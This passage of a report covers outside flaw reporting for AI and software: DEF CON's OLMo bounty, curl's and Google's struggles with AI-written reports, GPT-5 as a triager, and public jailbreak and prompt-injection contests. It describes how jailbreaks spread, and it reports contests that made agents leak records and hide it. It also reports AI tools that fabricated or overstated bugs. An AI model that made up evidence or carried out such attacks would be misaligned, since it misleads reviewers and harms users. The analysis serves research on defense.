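Participants also needed better instructions. McGregor and colleagues suggest a report template and a public list of accepted and perhaps rejected reports, so that judges don't have to explain the same standard to everyone. Farley independently asked for a worked example. McGregor and colleagues also want participants to be able to label each answer as safe or unsafe, because the automatic scores caused confusion and people had to describe their own ratings in free text. Spot checks found several reports whose data didn't support their arguments. The organisers would use reputation records to exclude the people who submitted such reports, though these records also favour established reporters.

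The most demanding recommendation is that documentation cover the whole system. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the event's setup was more permissive than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer. Participants couldn't see this, and many of their reports reflected the setup. A company could similarly publish accurate figures for a model and for its filter and still mislead people about how the two work together.

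Judges also need to know enough to assess the uses a company advertises. The panel had legal experts available, and had to decide questions such as whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues advise organisations that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use and making the model refuse it. This is sensible if the model does refuse, but a company that changes only the documentation can avoid flaw reports by promising less while people go on using the model as before.

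### Why an online queue might work differently

McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed if they hadn't been able to talk to participants in person. Farley had a useful conversation with a judge who happened to walk past. On Sunday, he explained an unclear report face to face and earned $50 for it. With only a web form, he might have received a rejection and gone home.

Feedback was worth the judges' time partly because people came back within hours and used it. Suppose a judge spends 15 minutes advising each person whose first report fails. Each good report then takes an hour of advice if one in four people returns with one, but ten hours if only one in forty does. The event doesn't show which rate is more realistic online, where people can submit a report and never return.

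The participants also had similar backgrounds, which McGregor and colleagues think made their reports easier to judge. An online programme would have no closing date and would get reports from doctors, teenagers and people who had never heard of red teaming. It might also get thousands of reports instead of 200.

The event provides little evidence about how often the panel wrongly rejected reports. The organisers planned to publish every report and appeal, which would let other experts regrade the rejected reports without knowing the original decisions. McGregor and colleagues don't include such a check, so the panel's error rate is unknown.

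### Later attempts

Other researchers have adopted parts of the approach. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard templates for flaw reports, and the form Longpre and colleagues designed in 2026 gives reporters much more structure than the DEF CON participants had.

AI Village announced a third event for DEF CON in August 2025. This time it planned to pay people for finding errors in evaluations, the sets of test questions and scoring code that developers use to support the claims on a model card. The organisers had learned in 2024 that faulty evaluations could give false assurance about a model, and that companies had trouble using large numbers of participants' reports.

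The plan later changed to an online event, which could have tested whether the method works without a help desk. But a page on AI Village's website still describes the event as about a month away and lists no results. Neither of the group's two competitions at DEF CON in August 2026 involved flaw reports. In one, participants built AI agents to attack practice targets, and in the other they helped AI models play Pokémon. Shea-Blymyer returned to present an interview study with a colleague, Jessica Ji. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* gives as a reason for the study that, two years after the OLMo event, reporting was still inconsistent and didn't provide the information needed to improve the field.

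## Machine-written reports, automated screening and reputation

The judges at DEF CON had 200 reports, a deadline, and could talk to the people who wrote them. An ordinary reporting channel stays open all year, and anyone with a chatbot can send it a plausible report within minutes. Refuting that report takes an expert much longer. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, analyzed an example in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The report blamed a function that didn't exist and included made-up output from a debugging tool for a crash that never happened. Each invented detail looked like evidence, so somebody had to check it against the real code.

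AI companies publish little about the reports they receive. Stenberg has published detailed figures for curl, so the problem is easier to measure in software security.

### The end of curl's bounty

curl started paying for reports of vulnerabilities in 2019. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine ones, or about $1,100 each, as Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). But only about 5% of the reports received so far that year had been genuine. Stenberg classed about 20% as "AI slop", and suspected AI in many of the other bad ones.

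Three or four of the security team's seven members each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. At a 5% success rate, the team had to handle 20 reports to find one vulnerability, which took 30 to 240 hours. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it.

He tried milder remedies first. According to LWN's account of one of his talks, he added a question about whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough.

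curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. A month later Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again* (2026) that it would return to HackerOne, still without rewards, partly because GitHub offered no way to publish rejected reports. The number of reports had dropped substantially, though he wondered whether people had simply not found the new address.

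The relief didn't last, and by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. They were also much better. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI-written reports became common. By late spring, the team was receiving more than one report a day and confirming about one vulnerability a week, compared with two reports a week and about one vulnerability every ten weeks in the first half of 2025.

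Ending the bounty probably deterred some people who were sending reports on the chance of being paid. But AI tools improved during the same few months, so curl's figures can't separate the two effects. They do show that people will send many reports without the prospect of payment.

### When most of the reports are right

Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared by October 2026. All of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in the previous few months involved AI to some extent, and they often came with a working demonstration. Stenberg considers this situation much harder to manage than the earlier flood of invented reports.

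A real fault takes longer to handle than a fake report, which a reviewer can dismiss after discovering that the function it describes doesn't exist. The team has to establish whether anyone could exploit the fault, write and check a fix, find out when the fault first appeared, and explain it to users. In spring, Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on this. curl refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that its maintainers could rest, although customers with paid support contracts still got help. In late October it received about 10 new reports a day for several days (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*).

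Many of the faults that AI systems find in curl are real but hardly matter. The systems try strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, and the people running them are eager to call the result a vulnerability, even if no existing application ever uses that combination.

A test in November shows how large the gap is. At curl's request, a scanning service run by Anthropic searched its code and sent back 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

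| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one had the problem backwards, and its proposed correction would have created the weakness it described. Still, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to something worth correcting. Only 11% were vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as one. A reviewer who checked only whether the findings were true would have accepted nearly all of them, though very few endangered anyone.

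Since October 26, curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities below high severity publicly on GitHub. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that each report still takes as much work, but he hopes more people will share it. Anyone can comment on an assessment, and the team will reconsider a rejection given a convincing argument (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). However, attackers also see the flaws before users have a fix. An AI company could handle reports of harmless odd behavior this way, but not reports of a working jailbreak for dangerous material.

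### Google closes one of its programmes

Google started paying for reports of flaws in its own open-source software in August 2022, with rewards from $100 to $31,337. In March 2026 it complained that some AI-generated reports contained hallucinations or described bugs with little effect on security. It began requiring stronger proof for some projects, such as reproducing the fault in OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service (CSO Online, 2026, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*).

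That wasn't enough, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme, citing "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. The programme still takes reports about the supply chain, such as a way to tamper with the software before users receive it, and will process anything people sent before that date. Google directs everyone else to its other bounties or to a scheme that pays for security improvements to the code. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, describes a suspension until 2027, but Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of that year.

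Google's complaint seems to contradict Stenberg's statement that false reports have almost disappeared. The difference may be due to money, since Google was still paying and curl wasn't. Google and Stenberg may also be counting different things. If "not valid" includes real bugs that don't endanger anyone, then 89% of the findings that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl were invalid too. Google hasn't said how many reports it received or why it rejected them, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

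### GPT-5 as the first reviewer

AI has made reports quicker to write, and the people who receive them would like to use it to sort them faster. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on 9,942 reports that HackerOne had made public. Companies had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400 as spam, not applicable, or informative but requiring no action. The researchers set aside a fifth of the reports as a test set and asked GPT-5 to classify each report in that set as valid or invalid.

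GPT-5 classified 82% of the reports correctly. A program that accepted every report would have scored higher, because about 86% of them were valid. GPT-5 recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones.

Most programmes instead receive far more invalid reports than valid ones. Suppose a thousand reports arrive and 5% are valid, as at curl in mid-2025. GPT-5 would pass about 46 of the 50 valid reports and 689 of the 950 invalid ones, so 6% of those it passed would be valid. If each report takes half an hour to review, the reviewers would save about 133 of their 500 hours and lose four or five valid reports.

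The study also tested DeepSeek, another LLM, and RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers had trained on the other four-fifths of the reports. The table applies each system's accuracy to the same invented queue:

| Screen | Valid reports passed, of 50 | Invalid reports passed, of 950 | Share of passed reports that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 689 | 6% |
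| DeepSeek | 42 | 533 | 7% |
| Trained RoBERTa | 48 | 546 | 8% |
| GPT-5 with similar past cases | 45 | 137 | 25% |

For the last row, the researchers gave GPT-5 the three most similar earlier reports, with an explanation of why reviewers had rejected any that were invalid. The share of invalid reports it recognised rose from 29% to 86%. But they tried this only on reports of leaked information, the most common type, so the 25% figure assumes that the method would work as well on other types. Giving GPT-5 a list of what each company's programme covered, without the past cases, made it less accurate.

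Past cases help most when reports repeat each other. In the paper's example, GPT-5 corrected a wrong answer after the system retrieved an earlier report that the new one had cited. Retrieving earlier reports would be useful in a queue where many people run the same tools and find the same faults. It would help less with reports of a new kind of failure, which an AI safety team would least want to reject.

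The test has other limits. Reports that both sides agreed to publish are hardly typical of those that arrive in a queue, and some of the published ones may have been in GPT-5's training data. GPT-5 also couldn't process the videos or screenshots that some reporters relied on.

GPT-5 is now old, and no comparable test of a 2026 model seems to have appeared. The closest evidence is how often curl's maintainers agreed when newer systems classed a fault as a vulnerability. In May, an analysis with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, called another an ordinary bug and rejected three. The November scan was better at finding real faults but still overstated most of them. Neither exercise measured how many genuine vulnerabilities the system dismissed, which a receiver would need to know before letting a model reject reports that no person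 has read.

For now, models are safer to use for work that a person can easily check, such as grouping duplicates, asking for missing details or running a demonstration. A programme that wants to reject reports automatically should have people read a random sample of the rejections. If three out of 100 sampled reports are good, about 3% of all rejected reports probably are too, which in a large queue could be more good reports than the programme is willing to lose.

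### Does reputation bias reviewers?

Receivers can also sort reports by sender. HackerOne keeps a reputation score for each reporter, adding seven points for an accepted report that leads to a fix and taking away five for one that isn't applicable and ten for spam.

Zheng and colleagues looked for signs that this score affects decisions. They used software to find 259 pairs of reports that described the same type of weakness in very similar words but had different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs (60%), and the reporter with the lower reputation did in about 25%. In the rest, the two reporters had equal scores. Excluding those pairs, the reporter with the higher reputation did better 70% of the time.

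In one pair of reports, two people reported that two websites lacked the same protection against disguised buttons, and their demonstrations were nearly identical. Palo Alto Software accepted the report from the person with 8,342 points. The Kubernetes project marked the report from the person with 44 points as informative because the weakness didn't let an attacker change anything sensitive.

That example also shows why the comparison can't prove bias. The reports went to different organisations about different websites, and the same weakness can be serious on one site and harmless on another. The scores came from public profiles, so they could include points the reporter gained or lost from that same report. Experienced reporters may also choose better targets.

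A second comparison has a similar problem. Among reports that the trained RoBERTa model would have rejected, companies had accepted 59% of those from people with high reputations and 31% of those from people with low ones. Zheng and colleagues interpret this gap as leniency. But if experienced people send better reports, unbiased reviewers would also accept more of their reports that the model would reject. Researchers could test for bias more directly by giving reviewers the same report under different names and reputation scores.

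Even an accurate reputation score can be unfair to newcomers. Suppose established reporters send 200 of the thousand reports, of which 30 are valid, and newcomers send the other 800, of which 20 are valid. At half an hour per report, reviewers who read only the established group's reports would spend 100 hours instead of 500, but they would miss all 20 valid reports from newcomers. One of those newcomers might be someone like the security engineer at DEF CON, whose first reports earned nothing.

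Bad reputations are also easy to discard. Stenberg found that losing points worried experienced HackerOne users but meant little to people who could open another account. Reviewers therefore can't tell a beginner from someone who was recently banned, so strict screening means treating both as suspect. Stenberg still expects to need some shared record of how reporters have behaved in other projects.

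It makes more sense to use reputation to set the reading order. The reviewers in the example could read the 200 established reports first, then choose 100 of the others at random. Those would take another 50 hours and contain two or three valid reports on average. That is few for the time spent, but the programme could use the sample to estimate roughly how much it loses by ignoring newcomers, and a few newcomers would get a chance to build a record.

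### Demonstrations, limits, deposits and rewards

Reviewers who ask for a working demonstration are judging the report instead of the sender. A demonstration used to show that the reporter had put in some effort, because building one was among the hardest parts of the job. Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". A demonstration still proves that the fault exists, so requiring one screens out the made-up faults that wasted so much time in 2025. But it doesn't prove that the fault matters, so the requirement would have let through most of the 36 ordinary bugs in Anthropic's scan.

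A limit on submissions makes people choose their best work. Since October, curl has allowed each contributor only two open proposals for changes to its code, whether or not they used AI. It hasn't set the same limit for vulnerability reports, but in February Stenberg wanted reporting platforms to offer limits on how often people could submit and a minimum account age. A minimum account age would stop someone from returning under a new name the next day. It would also delay a beginner who had found something urgent, so a programme would need an exception for urgent reports.

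Stenberg also considered a deposit that curl would refund for a proper report, but he thought it rather hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it. A small deposit wouldn't have deterred many people who send reports on the off chance of a reward. The average reward was $1,100, so a report with a 5% chance of being genuine would earn $55 on average, while a $20 deposit would cost the sender $19 on average. Sending such a report would stop being profitable only at a deposit of about $58, which a student who had found a real flaw might be unable to risk. If there is no reward, any deposit mainly deters people who are trying to help.

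Removing the reward is simpler. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded rewards for many open-source projects, paused its payments in spring 2026, and Node.js kept accepting reports without paying for them. HackerOne said the balance between finding faults and the capacity to fix them had shifted, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Before he ended curl's bounty, Stenberg acknowledged that some skilled people will stop looking for faults if nobody pays them.

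Google has kept its larger bug bounty programmes but shifted money towards difficult work that AI can't yet do cheaply. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that in May Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million, cut standard rewards for Chrome, and expected to pay out more in total than the record $17.1 million of 2025. The same policy would suit an AI company that receives hundreds of minor jailbreaks, although it would pay less for the kind of work newcomers usually start with.

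None of these measures adds reviewers. Stenberg's slides cite an example from Contrast Security, a security software company, in which a $315 AI scan produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour on each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan. Whoever runs such a scan could do much of the sorting before sending anything. curl asks for at least a little of this in its vulnerability disclosure policy, where it tells reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words.

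### Erdős problems and claims that a machine can check

Mathematicians have found a better way to deal with AI-assisted work from strangers, at least for proofs, which software can check. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, and amateurs have been using AI to try to solve them. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to produce a proof of problem 728 that the Lean checker could verify. This took care of the most tedious part of the review, so nobody had to decide whether to spend an afternoon checking an undergraduate's AI-assisted work.

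People still had to work out what the problem was, because Erdős's wording allowed an interpretation that made it too easy, and an early attempt had answered that version. People also have to check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems that the website listed as open. The model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom didn't know about, which was useful but didn't make the results new.

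Some claims in AI safety could go through a similar check:

| Claim | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt gets past a model's safeguards | How often it works on a named version of the model | Whether the answer is accurate and dangerous |
| A safety test marks correct answers as wrong | What the scoring code does with those answers | Whether the error changes the test's conclusion |
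| A model fails at a task more often than its maker says | The failure rate on new questions | Whether the questions resemble real use |
| A theorem holds for an idealised AI | Every step of the proof | Whether the theorem applies to real systems |
| A training method will keep future AI obedient | Only how it performs on present models | Nearly everything else |

For the first three, the receiver should run the check on its own computers. A log from the reporter isn't enough, because a chatbot can invent a log as easily as it invented the crash in Stenberg's example. Suppose an unknown teenager sends a company a prompt and says that it defeats a safeguard 60% of the time. The company could run the prompt automatically 50 times in an isolated system. If the prompt succeeds around 30 times, the result supports the claim regardless of the teenager's age or reputation. If it never succeeds,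 the company can reject the report without taking up an expert's time, once it has confirmed that it tested the right version with the right settings.

An expert would still have to judge how much harm the answers could do. The curl project found that this is the slower part once most reports are true. But the expert would be spending that time on a real failure, and a first-time reporter would have reached the same stage as a famous one.

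The theories that fill forum queues mostly belong in the last row of the table. A contributor can sometimes move part of a theory further up by testing a prediction, as eggsyntax advises, and supplying the code so that a reviewer can rerun the test. The prediction could be about how a small open model will behave after a particular kind of training, for example.

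## Jailbreak communities and public attack competitions

Anyone with an account can check a jailbreak by pasting it into a chatbot and reading the answer. When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, people were already testing each other's jailbreaks on Jailbreak Chat, a public website Alex Albert had created early that year. Fortune (2023) reports that he collected prompts from Reddit and other forums, added his own and let visitors submit more. Albert compared getting a forbidden answer to unlocking the next level of a video game.

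According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), each prompt on the site was briefly vetted, then logged-in users voted it up if it worked and down if it didn't. They could change their votes later, so a prompt's score could fall once it stopped working. The votes didn't measure whether the answers a jailbreak produced could hurt anyone.

Other groups formed on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service with many invitation-only communities. One Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months. In May 2023 Pliny the Liberator, a prolific pseudonymous jailbreaker, started a Discord server called BASI PROMPT1NG where people could pool their efforts, according to an interview with VentureBeat. Pliny and a collaborator, John V, later talked to Latent Space about the server and about BT6, a hacker collective that tests both models and the systems around them.

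Most people who jailbreak chatbots probably never join a jailbreak community. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of about 900 chatbot users, roughly a quarter of whom had tried jailbreaking. They gave three reasons about equally often: entertainment, exploring what the chatbot could do, and getting specific information. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of the jailbreakers.

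### Why people publish what they find

Sharing was part of the hobby from the start. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 early jailbreakers and included sharing results with peers in their definition of red teaming an LLM. The interviewees borrowed freely from each other and were careful to give credit. One had collected examples in a blog post and insisted that other people had come up with most of them. Jailbreakers can earn this kind of recognition by posting publicly, but those who report confidentially get it only if the company chooses to credit them.

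Companies have also given people little reason to report jailbreaks, since few of their reporting policies accept them. Blue41, a security group at the university KU Leuven, says that companies "do not care about jailbreaking" and that it "cannot (entirely) disagree" with them.

Even academics can have trouble getting an answer. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Anything Now* that they disclosed their findings about jailbreaks to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT, a website where people share prompts. By the time they submitted the paper, only one of the developers, LMSYS, had acknowledged the disclosure, though FlowGPT's security team was investigating.

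Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI* summarises Pliny's account of Anthropic's 2025 public challenge. Pliny ran into a bug in the interface, then called on the company to release the data it had collected. A contest that keeps attempts private is of little use to participants who want to learn from each other's attempts.

All these reasons fit what jailbreakers do, but no survey seems to have asked them why they published a particular find instead of reporting it. Some neither publish nor report their finds. Shen and her co-authors saw Discord users ask each other not to post prompts on public platforms, apparently so that companies wouldn't notice them. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A company that watches only public posts may therefore learn of a jailbreak months after people start using it.

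### What the early counts found

The first academic counts were small. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) examined 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific shared 36 over 250 days. The one-time contributors posted more jailbreaks in total than these 28 accounts.

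Most jailbreaks attracted little interest. The researchers grouped the prompts by similar wording into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and an average of two accounts shared each of these smaller families over 42 days. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts on average.

To see how long the prompts stayed effective, the researchers tried them with forbidden questions on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT:

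| Success rate | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large families, average | 69% | 67% | 10% |
| Large families, best prompt | 99.8% | 99.7% | 48% |
| Smaller families, average | 64% | 61% | 16% |
| Smaller families, best prompt | 100% | 100% | 87% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but most later stopped working. The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with one of these prompts, which suggests OpenAI had trained the model to recognise the prompts themselves. The fix was shallow, because slightly altered versions worked far more often.

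These figures come from a period when anyone could copy a paragraph from a website and get almost any answer from a leading model. During the study, the activity was already shifting to websites that collect prompts, which supplied more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks from September 2023. Jailbreak Chat has since closed. Old jailbreaks also work less often on newer models, as 0DIN found when it tried its collection on Claude Fable 5. No one seems to have published a similar count of public jailbreaks and their authors for 2026.

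### Turning a hobby into data

Public posts mostly show attacks that worked, while competitions also record the failures and have everyone attack the same targets. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early competition, HackAPrompt, in which about 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts. Participants faced ten challenges of increasing difficulty and could choose among three models. The goal was almost always to make the model print a particular phrase, so software could immediately tell whether an attempt had succeeded. But the phrase was harmless, and Inie and her co-authors wondered how much this artificial goal had shaped people's strategies.

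Gray Swan, the security company that runs attack contests with the UK AI Security Institute, sets more realistic goals. Participants try to make AI agents break their rules in simulated workplaces, for example by revealing a patient's medical records. In a spring 2025 contest, they could attack an agent by talking to it directly or by planting hostile text in something it would read. A contest late that year allowed only planted text, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent also concealed it in its answer to the user.

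| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Attacks judged successful | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per successful attack | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

The figures for the first contest come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and those for the second come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The last row leaves out the cost of running the contests. Even so, the figures in that row are very low, because most people play for fun, status or a small chance of a prize.

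No panel could have read 1.8 million attempts, so in the spring an AI system made the first decision and experts from the UK institute were available to hear appeals. Appeals can correct wrongful rejections but not undeserved successes, which nobody appeals. Gray Swan partly made up for this by applying a stricter AI judge before it chose 4,700 attacks for a permanent test set.

In the second contest, participants decided which attempts to submit for judging, and about 13% of the 67,634 submissions passed. For most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an LLM scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. The answer had to score above 7 on each. The organisers based that threshold on their experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it for this one.

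They also judged each attack only once. When they later reran some of the successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A "success" in these contests is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's safety bounty requires for the same kind of attack.

The organisers took more care over the comparison between models, hiding the names and shuffling them for each participant so that people couldn't target a company they disliked. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers knew more about each agent's task than a real criminal usually would, and the organisers had asked companies to turn off their extra filters, so these rates don't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

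### Who uses the results

The companies whose models are attacked help pay for these contests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors in the spring. Dziemian and colleagues report that Anthropic proposed the second contest, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on models anyone can download, while the UK institute and its US counterpart received all the attacks.

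Researchers can also replay old attacks on new models. Of the 2,679 attacks selected from the second contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google had probably made progress, but the comparison favours the newer model because some of the attacks were selected for defeating Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had yet had a chance to adapt any to Gemini 3 Pro.

Gray Swan has turned the contest into a series to keep the attacks current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents set up the way companies deploy them. Reflection, the company behind Beam, is sponsoring the bounty with other laboratories.

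### From the community to the laboratory

Before there were any contests, laboratories learned from jailbreakers by reading what they posted. Inie and her co-authors report that model developers used the best-known public collections because they urgently needed people who could find weaknesses in their models. Many shared prompts suddenly stopped working in November 2023, which is consistent with this account, though OpenAI didn't announce what it had changed or where it had found its examples.

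Private bounties give the clearest evidence that a laboratory kept and used an outsider's work. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks from three sources: submissions to Anthropic's bug bounty, government red teams, and academic papers. Most came from experienced people attacking safeguards in real use, whereas earlier research had relied mainly on attacks that academics devised. An outsider's report can therefore remain useful after the company has fixed the flaw.

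It is harder to tell how many people get jobs this way, because no laboratory seems to have published a count of the people it hired from contests or jailbreak communities. Gray Swan's offer of fast-tracked interviews didn't guarantee anyone a job.

### Does open sharing force repairs or arm abusers?

People who publish jailbreaks argue that companies fix what embarrasses them. The 2023 figures give this some support. The best prompt from the large, widely shared families lost half its effectiveness by November, while the best from the smaller families still worked 87% of the time. However, the researchers tested 129 prompts from smaller families and only 55 from large ones, so they were more likely to find an unusually durable prompt among the smaller families. Publicity also didn't produce quick fixes, since the earliest of the five most effective prompts had been online for more than 240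 days.

Meanwhile, anyone could copy those five prompts, which succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models, and attacks still spread between models this way. Of 44 selected attacks that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's second contest, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. Publishing an attack to pressure one company can therefore expose the users of a dozen more.

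There is clearly a criminal market for jailbroken models. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports on August 2026 research which found that a subscription service called Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok. Anyone could find the service through Google. The sellers may have developed their method themselves, so the case doesn't prove that they got it from a public forum.

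Publicity about a vulnerability can have consequences beyond a repair, but the most dramatic recent example is ambiguous. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior US official said the government had restricted Anthropic's newest models because of the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5's vulnerabilities. The official's statement doesn't establish that any public post prompted the decision.

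Gray Swan's approach to publication was a sensible compromise. It released the testing software and only 95 of the successful attacks, all against a freely downloadable Qwen model, after checking that none worked on the closed models. Developers got what they needed to fix the flaws, and the public learned how often each model failed. This approach depends on companies responding to the organiser. Someone whose report has gone unanswered for months has a better case for publishing, and could start by announcing that a flaw exists without giving the prompt.

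### What people still add

AI systems can now do much of this work. Gray Swan sells an automated attacker called Shade, which Anthropic has used to test its models. If software finds the same flaws overnight, a lab has less reason to run a contest or read an outsider's report.

The most careful comparison of human and automated attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors came from HackAPrompt and three leading laboratories. It compares a contest of more than 500 people with an automated search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly proposed and improved attacks. Across the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries at each.

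Much of that advantage came from the number of people taking part. Hundreds of people could try a scenario, each with their own ideas, but the search had only one run. Just three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues warn that people also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. The crowd beat one run of a 2025 system, but a typical participant probably wouldn't have.

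Another comparison favours automation. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But participants who could automate an attack may have been more skilled to begin with, and people still had to decide what to automate.

Both studies are old by the standards of AI. The model that generated the automated attacks in the first is several generations behind. Today's models would probably do better, but no one seems to have repeated the comparison with them.

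People may keep an advantage over automated methods in finding new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the automated attacks, only ones already in the literature or online. In Gray Swan's second contest, by contrast, one participant wrote a set of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three others each wrote a smaller set that also worked widely. Organisers couldn't easily have picked out these four in advance, which is a good reason to let anyone enter.

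*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* compares what organisers tell human and AI red teamers. It concludes that AI agents need detailed instructions about methods, while people can use their own judgement to turn a situation into an attack. Agents can work through almost any interface, but people usually get a simple chat window.

A laboratory could combine automated and human attacks by running its automated attacker first and paying people only for the jailbreaks it misses. That would spare reviewers thousands of routine jailbreaks. But the contest would be harder for beginners, who usually start by rediscovering attacks that already work, so the organisers would need to keep some easier targets for them to practise on.

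## What outsiders have found

The organisers of a public contest choose the target and decide what counts as success. Supporters of open intake make a larger claim, that outsiders working on their own initiative notice important things nobody asked them to look for. Five finds made between 2020 and 2026 support this, although few of the people who made them were amateurs.

### Reading a model's unfinished guesses

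In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong. The post described a way to look inside GPT-2, a language model that anyone could download, and called it the logit lens.

GPT-2 predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The largest version represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers and passes the list through 48 layers, each of which changes it. At the end, the model multiplies the list by a large table, W, to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens it knows. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

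prediction = softmax(W × list after layer 48)

The logit lens applies that last step early, as if the model had to stop and answer after layer k:

guess at layer k = softmax(W × list after layer k)

The guesses from early layers were often nonsense or only the right kind of word, but they improved from layer to layer and often came close to the final answer well before the last layer. In one example, GPT-2 read the words "model with 175" from the GPT-3 paper's abstract. It first guessed that "million" came next, then settled on a comma, but the correct word was "billion".

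The post came with code that readers could run online to check all this. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, questioned part of the interpretation. nostalgebraist had measured how far each layer's guess was from the final answer and found an abrupt jump after the first layer, as if the model immediately discarded the word it had just read. Gurkenglas and algon33 suggested also measuring how far each guess was from that word. By this measure the jump was much smaller, and the model seemed to preserve some rare words, such as "plasma", into later layers. nostalgebraist added the new results to the post.

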